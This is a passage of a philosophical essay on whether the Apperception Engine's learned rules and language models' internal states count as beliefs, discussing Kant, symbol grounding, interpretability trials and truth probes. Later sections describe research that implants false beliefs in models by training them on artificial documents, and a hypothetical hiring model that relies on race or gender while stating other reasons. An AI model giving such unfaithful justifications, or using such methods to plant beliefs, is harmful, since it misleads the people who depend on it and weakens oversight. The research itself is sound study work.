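Evans gave the engine a small version of this problem. Two noisy light sensors produced 50 readings, presented one at a time, each a three-digit binary code for a shade of grey. The engine had to classify each of the 49 neighbouring pairs of readings as simultaneous or successive, which allows 2⁴⁹ combinations, over 500 trillion. It sorted the codes into two classes, p (in effect "on") and q (in effect "off"), and found a theory much like the earlier one with a third light. In the new theory, q passes around a ring of three sensors, one of which, *c*, is unseen.

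### Judgements and perceptions

Only some of these states can be true or false. Evans distinguishes perceiving the particular dirtiness of a particular jumper from believing that the jumper is dirty. The belief is a judgement, which brings the jumper under the general concept "dirty". English grammar marks the difference, since we see *the baby in the cot* but believe *that the baby is in the cot*. Evans follows Kant in holding that the senses never err, because they "do not judge at all".

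For the engine, then, the code 100 from sensor *a* is neither true nor false. A belief becomes possible only when the system classifies the code and produces `p(a)`. In the basic version, the input is already in the form `on(a)`, so somebody outside the engine has judged that the reading falls under "on". In the raw-input version, the system classifies the reading itself. The network leaves the borderline code 011 open between p and q, so the rest of the theory has to determine which applies. This is the closest the engine comes to counting a reading as something, because the same code could be p at one step and q at another.

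Some people dispute that perceptions lack truth conditions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to people who know they are equal. These people judge the lines correctly, so the error seems to lie in their perception. But even if perceptions have truth conditions too, the rules still have them.

### Whether unity is enough

The weak point is step 5. Evans considers two interpretations of Kant and adopts the one on which experience is just unified readings. On the other, experience requires unified readings and perhaps something more, so a system could meet every condition and still not experience anything.

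The second reading fits a functionalist view of the mind, on which having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's View of the Mind and Consciousness of Self* credits Kant with such a view almost 200 years before philosophers named it. But even a functionalist has to ask whether these are the right functions, and the unity conditions look too easy to meet. Evans describes a degenerate interpretation of the two sensors that puts every code in class p and still meets the conditions. Only the engine's scoring rules it out, and Evans acknowledges that how he chooses between interpretations goes beyond Kant. If step 5 were right, a system that couldn't tell bright from dark would still count its readings as representing a world.

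The six-rule theory raises a similar doubt. Its facts `r(a,b)` and `r(b,a)` are there only to provide spatial unity. It is hard to believe that adding them could determine whether a system counts its readings as representations.

In *Artificial Understanding*, a master's thesis that extends the engine, Soeteman (2022) traces this problem to a mismatch with Kant. For Kant, the unity of consciousness is the unity of an act, in which one mind combines its representations according to rules. The engine instead requires that chains of relations connect all objects. Soeteman adds that the engine starts with ready-made objects, whereas Kant thinks we need to explain how a mind can represent an object at all. Evans concedes this about the sensors. Step 4 isn't fully implemented either. According to Soeteman, the code can place one reading after another without a causal rule that covers that particular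 succession.

Evans's remarks about rules also count against a finished theory. He writes that Kant's agent must keep constructing rules, and that if it stopped, it "would be merely a machine", but the engine stops when it has returned a theory.

### Baiasu's reply

The Kant scholar Sorin Baiasu gives the most direct published response in *The Challenge of (Self-)Consciousness* (2022). Baiasu accepts that combining readings under rules is necessary for original intentionality but denies that it is sufficient. Kant held that an "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations. Baiasu argues that a system can count a state as *its* representation of something only if it could become aware of the state as its own. The engine has no mechanism for becoming aware of its states in this way.

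To show that rules and constraints aren't enough, Baiasu imagines a thermostat that keeps a liquid from boiling. One rule switches on a cooler when the temperature nears the boiling point. Liquids boil at lower temperatures when air pressure falls, so a second rule uses a pressure sensor to adjust the first. The device has a rule and a constraint on that rule, but Baiasu thinks it plainly doesn't count its readings as anything.

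Evans could object that the manufacturer wrote this thermostat's rules, whereas the engine constructs its own, a freedom he considers very important. But if the thermostat worked out its second rule from a record of past boilings, most people would still say that it responds blindly, so constructing a rule doesn't seem to make the difference.

Baiasu's positive requirement is harder to accept. If nothing can represent the world without being able to think "I think", then babies and most animals have no original intentionality. Kant accepted something like this. Soeteman reports that he thought animals perceive things and notice differences between them but don't form concepts. Someone who is confident that a dog believes its food is in the cupboard will reject the requirement, and with it this objection to the engine. Rousse's *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* sets a similar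 requirement for reflective self-consciousness, which involves taking a stand on how things are and revising it for reasons. But it distinguishes this from a more basic, unreflective awareness, which a dog might have.

The disagreement with Evans may be smaller than it looks. Baiasu notes that Evans claimed in a 2017 paper that such a machine is a cognitive agent, but did not repeat the claim in the 2022 paper, and that Evans acknowledged the influence of Baiasu's criticism. Even so, Evans promises in the abstract of the 2022 paper to show "what it is like for the system to construct a unified experience". He also states in that paper that the engine implements no aspect of self-consciousness. He plans to let it perceive some of its own activity and build a theory of that activity. The new theory might contain an atom such as `formed(rule3)`, but whether that atom meant anything to the system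 would be as open a question as it is for `on(a)`.

### Taking the names away

In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names that assumed what the researchers had to prove. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND will easily believe that the program understands. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced.

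If we do this to the six-rule theory, including `on` and `off`, we get:

```
z1(X) → z4(X)
z1(X) ⊃– z2(X)
z2(X) → z4(X)
z2(X) ⊃– z3(X)
z3(X) → z5(X)
z3(X) ⊃– z1(X)
```

The engine would run this version exactly as before. A reader can still see that something goes through three phases, two of which share a feature the third lacks. That is true of the lights, but also of a waltz, which has one strong beat followed by two weak ones. The rules still have a structure but no longer have a subject matter, so the second premise of Evans's argument, that each rule has a truth condition, depends on something besides the rules.

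The theory the engine learned from the grey codes loses even more of its apparent meaning when its terms are renamed. Evans describes its objects s1, s2 and s3 as parts of space, `sw` as the whole of space, and `in2` as the relation of one space being inside another. On this reading, the starting fact `in2(sw,sw)` means that the whole of space is inside itself. Nobody would want to attribute that belief to the system. Without the English names, the fact only links an object to itself. It is there because a constraint requires every "space" to stand in this relation to exactly one "space", and the largest one has nothing else to be in.

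### Rules without understanding, and symbols without grounding

John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) turns this kind of worry into an argument against machine understanding in general. Searle imagines someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, this person writes answers that a Chinese speaker would find sensible, but doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

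The same person could run the renamed theory by hand and predict every reading without learning that it was about lights. They could also check that it meets the unity conditions. So if the argument works, it counts against step 5.

Many of Searle's critics reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rulebook and do everything in their head, and would still not understand Chinese. But he is assuming that the person understands whatever a system inside their head understands, which the critics deny. Other critics propose connecting the room to cameras and a robot body. Searle answers that this only gives the person more symbols to process. That may be right about what the person knows, but it is less convincing about what the symbols mean, because once a camera produces `z4(a)` whenever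 light *a* is on, a reader can no longer interpret the rules as describing a waltz.

Stevan Harnad made that connection central in "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990). He compares a system of pure symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. The renamed theory has the same problem, since looking up z1 leads to z2 and z4, and looking those up leads to more z's. Harnad proposes grounding some elementary symbols in an ability to sort sensory input into categories, an ability he thought neural networks might learn. Other symbols can then get their meaning from combinations of these. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description alone.

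The raw-input version of the engine fits this proposal fairly well. Its network sorts codes into p and q, which grounds those two predicates. The unseen sensor *c* is like the zebra, because `q(c)` applies a grounded predicate to something the system has never sensed. Evans also has the engine invent a shade of grey for *c* at every step. The engine can pick any shade of the right class, and no reading from *c* constrains the choice, so these imagined shades don't connect the symbol *c* to anything in the world.

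### What p1, p2 and p3 mean

It is harder to say what could give meaning to a predicate that the engine invents than to `on` or `q`. People chose the name `on`, and sensors cause the system to apply `q`, but the invented predicates p1, p2 and p3 in the six-rule theory have neither a name that people chose nor sensors that cause the system to apply them.

One possibility is their role in the rules and constraints. In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to state a theory without its invented terms, by saying only that there are some properties related in such-and-such a way. If we take "on" and "off" as understood, we can go further here and find three properties that fit. In the theory's trace, a light is in p3 exactly when it is off. It is in p2 when it is on now and will be off next, and in p1 when it is on now and will still be on next. If that is all these predicates mean,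 the six rules come to this:

| Rule | With the definitions put in | Can it be false? |
|---|---|---|
| `p1(X) → on(X)` | A light that is on now and next is on now | No |
| `p2(X) → on(X)` | A light that is on now and off next is on now | No |
| `p3(X) → off(X)` | A light that is off is off | No |
| `p1(X) ⊃– p2(X)` | A light that is on now and next will be off the step after | Yes |
| `p2(X) ⊃– p3(X)` | A light that is on now and off next will be off next | No |
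| `p3(X) ⊃– p1(X)` | A light that is off now will be on for the next two steps | Yes |

On this reading, only two of the theory's six rules are claims about how lights behave. The other four are true by definition, so a reader who goes line by line and counts six general beliefs includes four that no light could show to be false.

Alternatively, p1, p2 and p3 could stand for hidden states of the lights, such as the positions of a dial, in which case all six rules are real claims. But the role of these symbols in the theory can't establish this reading, because the three defined properties fit the rules just as well, and they exist whether or not there is a dial. The mathematician Max Newman raised a general version of this difficulty against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Saying only that some properties have a certain structure tells us very little, since there are nearly always properties that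 do.

A causal link to sensors would help fix the meaning of some predicates, but not of p1 and p2. These two go with the same sensor reading at any single moment and differ only in what follows, so a sensor could not distinguish them. Even when a predicate is grounded in a sensor, some doubt remains about what it means. If sunlight falls on sensor *a* while its light is off, the network will produce `p(a)`. This belief is false if p means that the light is on and true if p means that the sensor is receiving a lot of light, but the causal link is the same in both cases.

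Some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, would settle such cases by asking what a state is for. If a shutter is supposed to open when the light is on, then `p(a)` is wrong when sunlight triggers it. The engine has no shutter, and it keeps p1, p2 and p3 only because they help it reproduce the record with a short theory. The defined properties serve that purpose just as well as hidden dials do, so I think this test favours the thinner reading, on which four of the rules are trivial.

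One might object that the engine's meaning is derivative after all, because any purpose it has comes from its designers. Dennett replies that natural selection "designed" people in much the same way, so if a borrowed purpose makes meaning derivative, ours is derivative too. Someone who finds that absurd needs another way to explain what makes human meaning original.

The invented predicates also show that "derived" can mean two things. Nobody stipulated what p2 means, so it didn't inherit a meaning as Haugeland's secret signal did. A reader has to work out the meaning and can get it wrong, as Evans and colleagues did when they mixed up left and right in the Rule 110 theory. They couldn't have made that mistake if the meaning were simply up to the reader. In this sense, how the system works and its connection to the sensors determine at least part of what its symbols mean. But that doesn't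 give the symbols a meaning *for* the system. By Evans's definition, the engine would have to count p2 as representing something, and nothing it does with p2 requires that.

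## How far people can read beliefs off rule sets and neural networks

Even if a learned rule does state a belief, someone still has to work out which belief it is. How hard that is depends partly on the kind of program. Evans and colleagues divide programs that learn to model a changing world into three kinds, according to how much of the model people can read. Applied to the two lights, the division looks like this:

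| How the model stores the present state | What computes the next state | What a reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| As a list of numbers | A neural network | Neither what state the system takes the lights to be in nor why it expects the next one |
| In symbols, such as `p2(a)` | A neural network | What state the system takes the lights to be in, but not why it expects the next one |
| In symbols, such as `p2(a)` | Rules, such as `p2(X) ⊃– p3(X)` | Both |

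The Apperception Engine belongs in the last row, but "both" needs some qualification. Evans and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that learned programs become less readable as they grow and contain more invented predicates, but add that even a large logic program will be easier to understand than a large array of numbers. That seems likely, though they didn't test it.

Evans gives an example from the block-pushing game Sokoban. One of the learned rules is

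`in1(X,C1) ∧ in2(Y,C2) ∧ below(C1,C2) ∧ action(south) → p3(Y)`

A reader can't tell what p3 means from this rule alone. But another rule moves any block in p3 down one cell, so p3 must mean that a block is being pushed south. We can then read the first rule as the belief that if the man moves south from the cell above a block, he pushes the block south. Here a reader needs only two rules, but the engine's theories can have over 20 rules, each with up to five conditions. Evans also concedes that only people comfortable with logic programs can read these theories, and that "interpretable" always means interpretable for a particular audience.

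### Trials with readers

Evans supports his claim about readability with his own readings of learned theories, while other researchers have tested whether people can use what a program has learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces this approach to Donald Michie, who distinguished three grades of machine learning in 1988. A weak learner gets better at predicting from data. A strong learner also puts what it has learned into symbols, as the Apperception Engine does. An ultra-strong learner teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better at the task than they would by studying the data themselves.

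According to the same paper, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues were the first to demonstrate ultra-strong learning in an experiment, published in 2018. They measured how comprehensible a program is by how accurately people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly. This is a reasonable test of whether someone has grasped a rule's truth condition, because a person who knows what would make "X is a grandparent of Y" true should be able to pick out the grandparents in an unfamiliar family.

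In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a Prolog course studied four short programs about family relations. Each program defined a relation named only p. The students answered seven questions about each program and tried to give p a meaningful name.

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score (out of 7) | Mean score of students who named it wrongly |
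|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

The ancestor program is about as long as the grandparent program, but it is recursive, meaning it defines p partly in terms of p. More than half the students failed to name it. So a program's length isn't a good guide to how hard it is to read.

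Students who found the right name also answered more questions correctly, but asking them to think of a name first didn't improve their answers. An invented predicate for "parent" made some programs shorter, but it helped only with the great-grandparent program under the hardest conditions, and that effect was not quite significant.

The grandfather result is hard to interpret. In the version with the invented predicate, as printed, X is a parent of Z and Z is the father of Y. X is therefore a paternal grandparent of either sex, so a student who read the program correctly would not have called it "grandfather". If the students saw the program as printed, some of the names marked wrong may have been correct.

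The second experiment used a fictitious chemistry with the same structure as the grandparent relation. Of 43 students, 22 first tried to work out the rule from examples. Thirteen of them wrote something down, and only one got it right. The 21 who did not get it right averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases, then 5.24 after seeing four rules that a learning program had found. Students who saw the rules without first looking for them averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different.

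The learned rules therefore gave these students something they couldn't get from the examples. But the students still got about a quarter of the answers wrong, even though they had all studied logic and Prolog and the program had only four rules.

### When explanations do harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested whether learned rules could teach people to play a game. They first used noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect in three groups of people, partly because most adults already play it well. They then disguised it as the "Island Game", in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets correspond to the lines in noughts and crosses, but the territories are not laid out in a grid.

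A program called MIPlain learned rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. The rule for a two-move win is to make a move that leaves the player with exactly two "pairs" and the opponent with none. A player has a pair when they hold two territories of a winning set and the third is still free. The researchers showed participants short English explanations of the rules, with highlighted pictures of the board, instead of the rules themselves.

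The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online who had done neither very well nor very badly on a first test. Half received explanations during training, and the other half saw only which moves were correct. The explanations made no difference on one-move wins, improved performance on two-move wins (p = 0.028), and worsened it on three-move wins (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues account for this with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation has to be short enough to learn, and applying it has to take less effort than solving the problem directly. The rule for one-move wins saves no effort, since a player can just look for a winning move. The rule for three-move wins has seven clauses when written out in full, which they think is too many.

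To measure how much there is to learn, they count the possible programs of the same size. If there are *m* patterns for a clause, *p* predicates and at most *j* conditions per clause, the number of programs with *n* clauses is at most

`m^n × p^((1+j)n)`

MIPlain used four patterns, two predicates and at most two conditions, which gives about a million possible programs with four clauses and about 34 billion with seven. Participants' written descriptions of their strategies suggested that people recruited online could manage about two clauses and students about four. The harm is a real finding, but the researchers took these limits from the same experiment they used to test the theory, so the explanation for the harm needs an independent test.

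In a separate group of participants who had received explanations, only two of 37 written descriptions of a two-move strategy met the researchers' standard for high quality, and none of the descriptions of a three-move strategy did. It seems that an explanation can improve how people play without enabling them to state the rule behind it, and a reader has to be able to state the rule to say what a system believes.

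Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) report in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* that people understood concepts better when they learned them in order of increasing complexity. People may therefore be able to read a theory in stages when it is too large to take in at once, though someone has to choose the stages.

### Translations by language models

Preparing explanations by hand is slow, so Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, had language models write them. The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test. With eight equally likely faults, a test that splits them into two groups of four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one fault from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits. A program learned this strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models turned the rules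 into English.

The analysis included 144 people, of whom 40 learned without explanations, 62 received explanations from the language models, and 42 received short explanations from experts. All of them then chose tests for circuits, for a blocked system of water pipes, and for finding a number in an ordered list. The type of explanation had no significant effect in any of the three domains.

Further analysis suggested that the experts' explanations did help people who had done well on their first question, at least with circuits. The language models' explanations didn't help this group. The researchers chose these comparisons after the main analysis found nothing, so the results only suggest what later trials could test.

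Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, rated the machine-written explanations above the hand-written templates from earlier trials. Some highly rated explanations were wrong because they ignored the structure of the circuit, and the researchers had to remove them. So a fluent English version of a rule may describe a different rule. The trial used models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may explain rules better, but researchers would have to check this by testing people's understanding, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends, rather than relying on language models' ratings.

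### Rules that run a system and rules that describe it

The rules in these trials were programs that a computer could run. Researchers also extract rules from neural networks after training, in order to describe what the networks do. Suppose that a network computes the next position of a light from its present position. There are only three positions, so we can give the network each one and write down the result:

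```
p1(X) ⊃– p2(X)
p2(X) ⊃– p3(X)
p3(X) ⊃– p1(X)
```

These are the causal rules of the six-rule theory, and they describe the network correctly, but the network doesn't use them. If we change the last rule so that it ends in p2, the network will still move lights from position 3 to position 1. When we made the same change to the engine's stored rule, the engine's predictions changed. Stored rules that run a system therefore meet Smith's condition that a belief must help cause the behaviour it explains, but we need further evidence to show that extracted rules do.

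That evidence has to come from inside the network, because the theory with hidden dials and the theory with a third light give the same readings at every step, and a network that worked like either one could produce them. Researchers could look for internal states that correspond to the three positions, change one, and check whether the network's next output changes as the rules imply. For larger problems, nobody could check all the outputs. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, the size used for Sokoban, has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions.

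A language model's explanation of its own answer is also an after-the-fact description. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) imagine a model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. It might rely on a candidate's race or gender while giving other reasons. They cite work by Zhou and Joachims showing how easy it is to justify a model's decisions in ways that don't reflect how the model made them.

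When a language model writes a world model as code for a planner to run, the code shows what the planner relies on, but it is only indirect evidence of what the language model itself represents.

### How a probe looks for a belief

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions of numbers, rather than in rules like `p3(X) ⊃– p1(X)`. The code that runs the model consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and no line of it is about Paris or cake. The model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and transforms these lists in a long series of layers. It uses the last list to assign a probability to every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations.

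Some critics hold that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans keep track of what is true, at least some of the time, because doing so helps them reproduce. A language model might likewise keep track of what is true because that helps it predict text, but whether it does is an empirical question.

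One way to investigate is with a probe, a small separate program that takes activations as input and tries to determine whether the model represents a sentence as true. Researchers typically build one as follows:

1. They collect sentences that they know to be true or false.
2. They run each sentence through the model and record the activations for its last token at one layer.
3. They fit a formula that gives a value near 1 for the true sentences and near 0 for the false ones.
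4. They try the formula on new sentences.

A common formula for a probe is `σ(w · h + b)`. Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights that set how much each activation counts, *b* is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Real models have thousands of activations per token at each layer, but suppose there were only two. If true sentences gave (2, 1) and false ones gave (−2, 1), a probe with *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = 0 would output 0.88 for the true sentences and 0.12 for the false ones. The probe's only input is the activations, so the difference must be in them.

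But this doesn't show that the difference has to do with truth. Perhaps the first activation is high for any sentence whose words often occur together, as they do in most of the collection's true sentences. Probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published in 2023 had a similar problem. They were very accurate on a collection with sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none with "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing, so the probes hadn't found a general representation of truth.

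### Four standards for a belief inside a network

Such failures led Herrmann and Levinstein to propose four standards that a representation should meet to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the beliefs a probe finds should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. People attribute beliefs to a model to explain why it performs well, and true beliefs would help explain that. However, accuracy can be tested only on settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. A probe may have picked up one of these properties instead.

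Herrmann and Levinstein offer this standard as a way to find beliefs, not as a definition of belief, so a belief can still be false. Similarly, a translator learning an unknown language has to begin by assuming that its speakers are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

*Coherence* has two parts. The beliefs should be consistent, so a model that strongly believes Paris is in France should also strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. The same probe should also work on combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model shouldn't believe both. But coherence alone is too weak to identify beliefs. The sentences that are true in a consistent work of fiction are also coherent,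 so a probe might find what is true in the story instead of what the model believes.

*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. If a probe trained on cities also works on numbers and plants, researchers can use it where they don't already know what the model believes. There is some evidence against uniformity in current models. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in the activations that separates true from false can differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement. A model could keep track of truth in different ways for different subjects, but people would then have trouble reading its beliefs.

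*Use*, the counterpart of Smith's causal condition, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and observing the output. For example, suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and the model now recommends holding a newspaper overhead, this is evidence that it was using that belief. It is hard to know what output to expect, because an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs but say different things.

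Herrmann and Levinstein look inside language models partly because they thought the models' behaviour offered too little evidence of belief. Offering people bets can show what they believe, but a language model has no use for the winnings. They also wrote in 2024 that language models do no long-term planning. Models now carry out long tasks with tools, so their behaviour offers more evidence than it did then.

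Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets the more ambitious goal of explaining AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. A central challenge, which he calls thought logging, is to build a system that records all the relevant attitudes of an AI system over time. He considers several methods, including probes, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, and sparse auto-encoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

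A probe provides much less than a thought log would, because it only tests sentences that someone has chosen. A log would also have to show which propositions matter to the system at each moment, and whether it believes them, wants them to be true or is only supposing them. The Apperception Engine's trace is closer to a log in one way, since it lists every fact that the theory implies at each step. But the engine puts all its sentences in a single category, so the trace can't show whether a sentence is a belief or a supposition.

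### Implanting false beliefs

When a model is right about nearly everything in a test, it is hard to separate what it believes from what is true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, got around this by trying to give models false beliefs. They chose 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility:

- Events after the model's training data ends, for example that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
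- Earlier events that could have happened but didn't, for example that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical errors, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Glaring errors, for example that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

They tried three ways to implant each claim in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. The first was a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation. The second, mechanistic editing, makes targeted changes to the weights thought to store a fact. For the third, they trained the model further on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the claim were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

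A model can repeat a claim without believing it, so the researchers gave the model tasks that didn't mention the claim but that believing it should affect. For one false claim, that cakes bake best at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F), they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

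Instructions and artificial documents both affected these indirect answers, except on some of the glaring errors. Mechanistic editing did poorly, often changing one consequence of a claim and leaving the others unchanged. In a rule set, by contrast, the interpreter applies an edited rule everywhere.

The researchers then challenged the models' false beliefs. They told a model that someone had just trained it on something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Beliefs that came from an instruction often collapsed. Those that came from artificial documents mostly survived, except for the glaring errors, and the models sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. In a test of six claims with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens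 of reasoning made almost no difference.

The model trained to believe in the cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. We could say that the model believes the law, that it doesn't, or that it has two conflicting beliefs that affect different tasks. Schwitzgebel's account, which allows for cases with no yes-or-no answer, seems to fit best.

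Slocum and colleagues also trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. The probe mostly classified the false claims as true and the corresponding facts as false, both for models trained on documents and for models that had only received an instruction. Yet the instructed models readily gave up the claim when challenged. The probe may therefore have detected what was true according to the conversation, much as it might detect what is true in a story. If the researchers had relied on this probe alone, they would have credited those models with beliefs that their behaviour didn't support.

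A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in it and collected 20 more subjects without implanting claims about them. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects to separate true from false, and tested them on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. But they could not distinguish real knowledge from any of the falsehoods about events after the end of the training data, or from those about three of the five earlier events.

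The three earlier events are better evidence than the later ones that training can create a false belief that a probe can't tell from a true one. The later events were surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and the false claim was that the event hadn't happened. The original model tended to give answers that fitted the false claim even before this training.

The model may not have disbelieved the falsehoods that the probes did catch. The researchers found that one probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. The artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on that difference.

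### A rule set and a language model on the same standards

We can now apply Herrmann and Levinstein's standards to both kinds of system, although they designed them only for language models.

| Standard | The six-rule theory | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High for sensor readings, impossible to check for hidden dials | High for simple facts, but probes may be tracking something else |
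| Coherence | Consistent, but with few ways to combine sentences | Covers any sentence, but consistency is imperfect |
| Uniformity | One language for every subject, but new symbols in every run | Partial |
| Use | Certain, because the interpreter applies the rules | Some evidence from experiments |

The engine does well on accuracy, as its results on the cellular automata showed. But a person has to interpret the rule set, as a probe does a neural network, and people make mistakes too. The students in the chemistry experiment answered about three quarters of the questions correctly with only four rules to read, and a theory with 20 rules would probably be harder. Running the theory on a computer can avoid many of these errors, but it shows what the theory predicts, not what p3 means.

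The engine's constraints keep its predictions consistent, but its language has no general way to express "not" or "or". A language model can process any sentence, including "Paris is not in France or Proust was a German author", but researchers can't assume that its classifications of such sentences as true or false will be consistent with one another.

In the engine's rules, the arrow in `p2(X) ⊃– p3(X)` always means "at the next step", whether the rule is about lights or music. But the invented predicates have no fixed meaning from one run to the next, so a reader who has worked out what p3 means in Sokoban has to start again with the two lights. Probes carry over to some extent. Slocum and colleagues checked that their ordinary probes worked on other collections of simple statements, but Marks and Tegmark's results suggest that this transfer has limits.

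Rule sets and neural networks differ most on use. In the engine, changing one symbol in one rule changes every prediction that depends on it. For language models, the experiments with implanted claims show that a claim can affect code, estimates and arguments, but not which activations carry the claim when it does. Slocum and colleagues needed 40,000 documents to change a model's belief about baking cakes, and the resulting change is spread over the network's weights, where no one could read it as a sentence.
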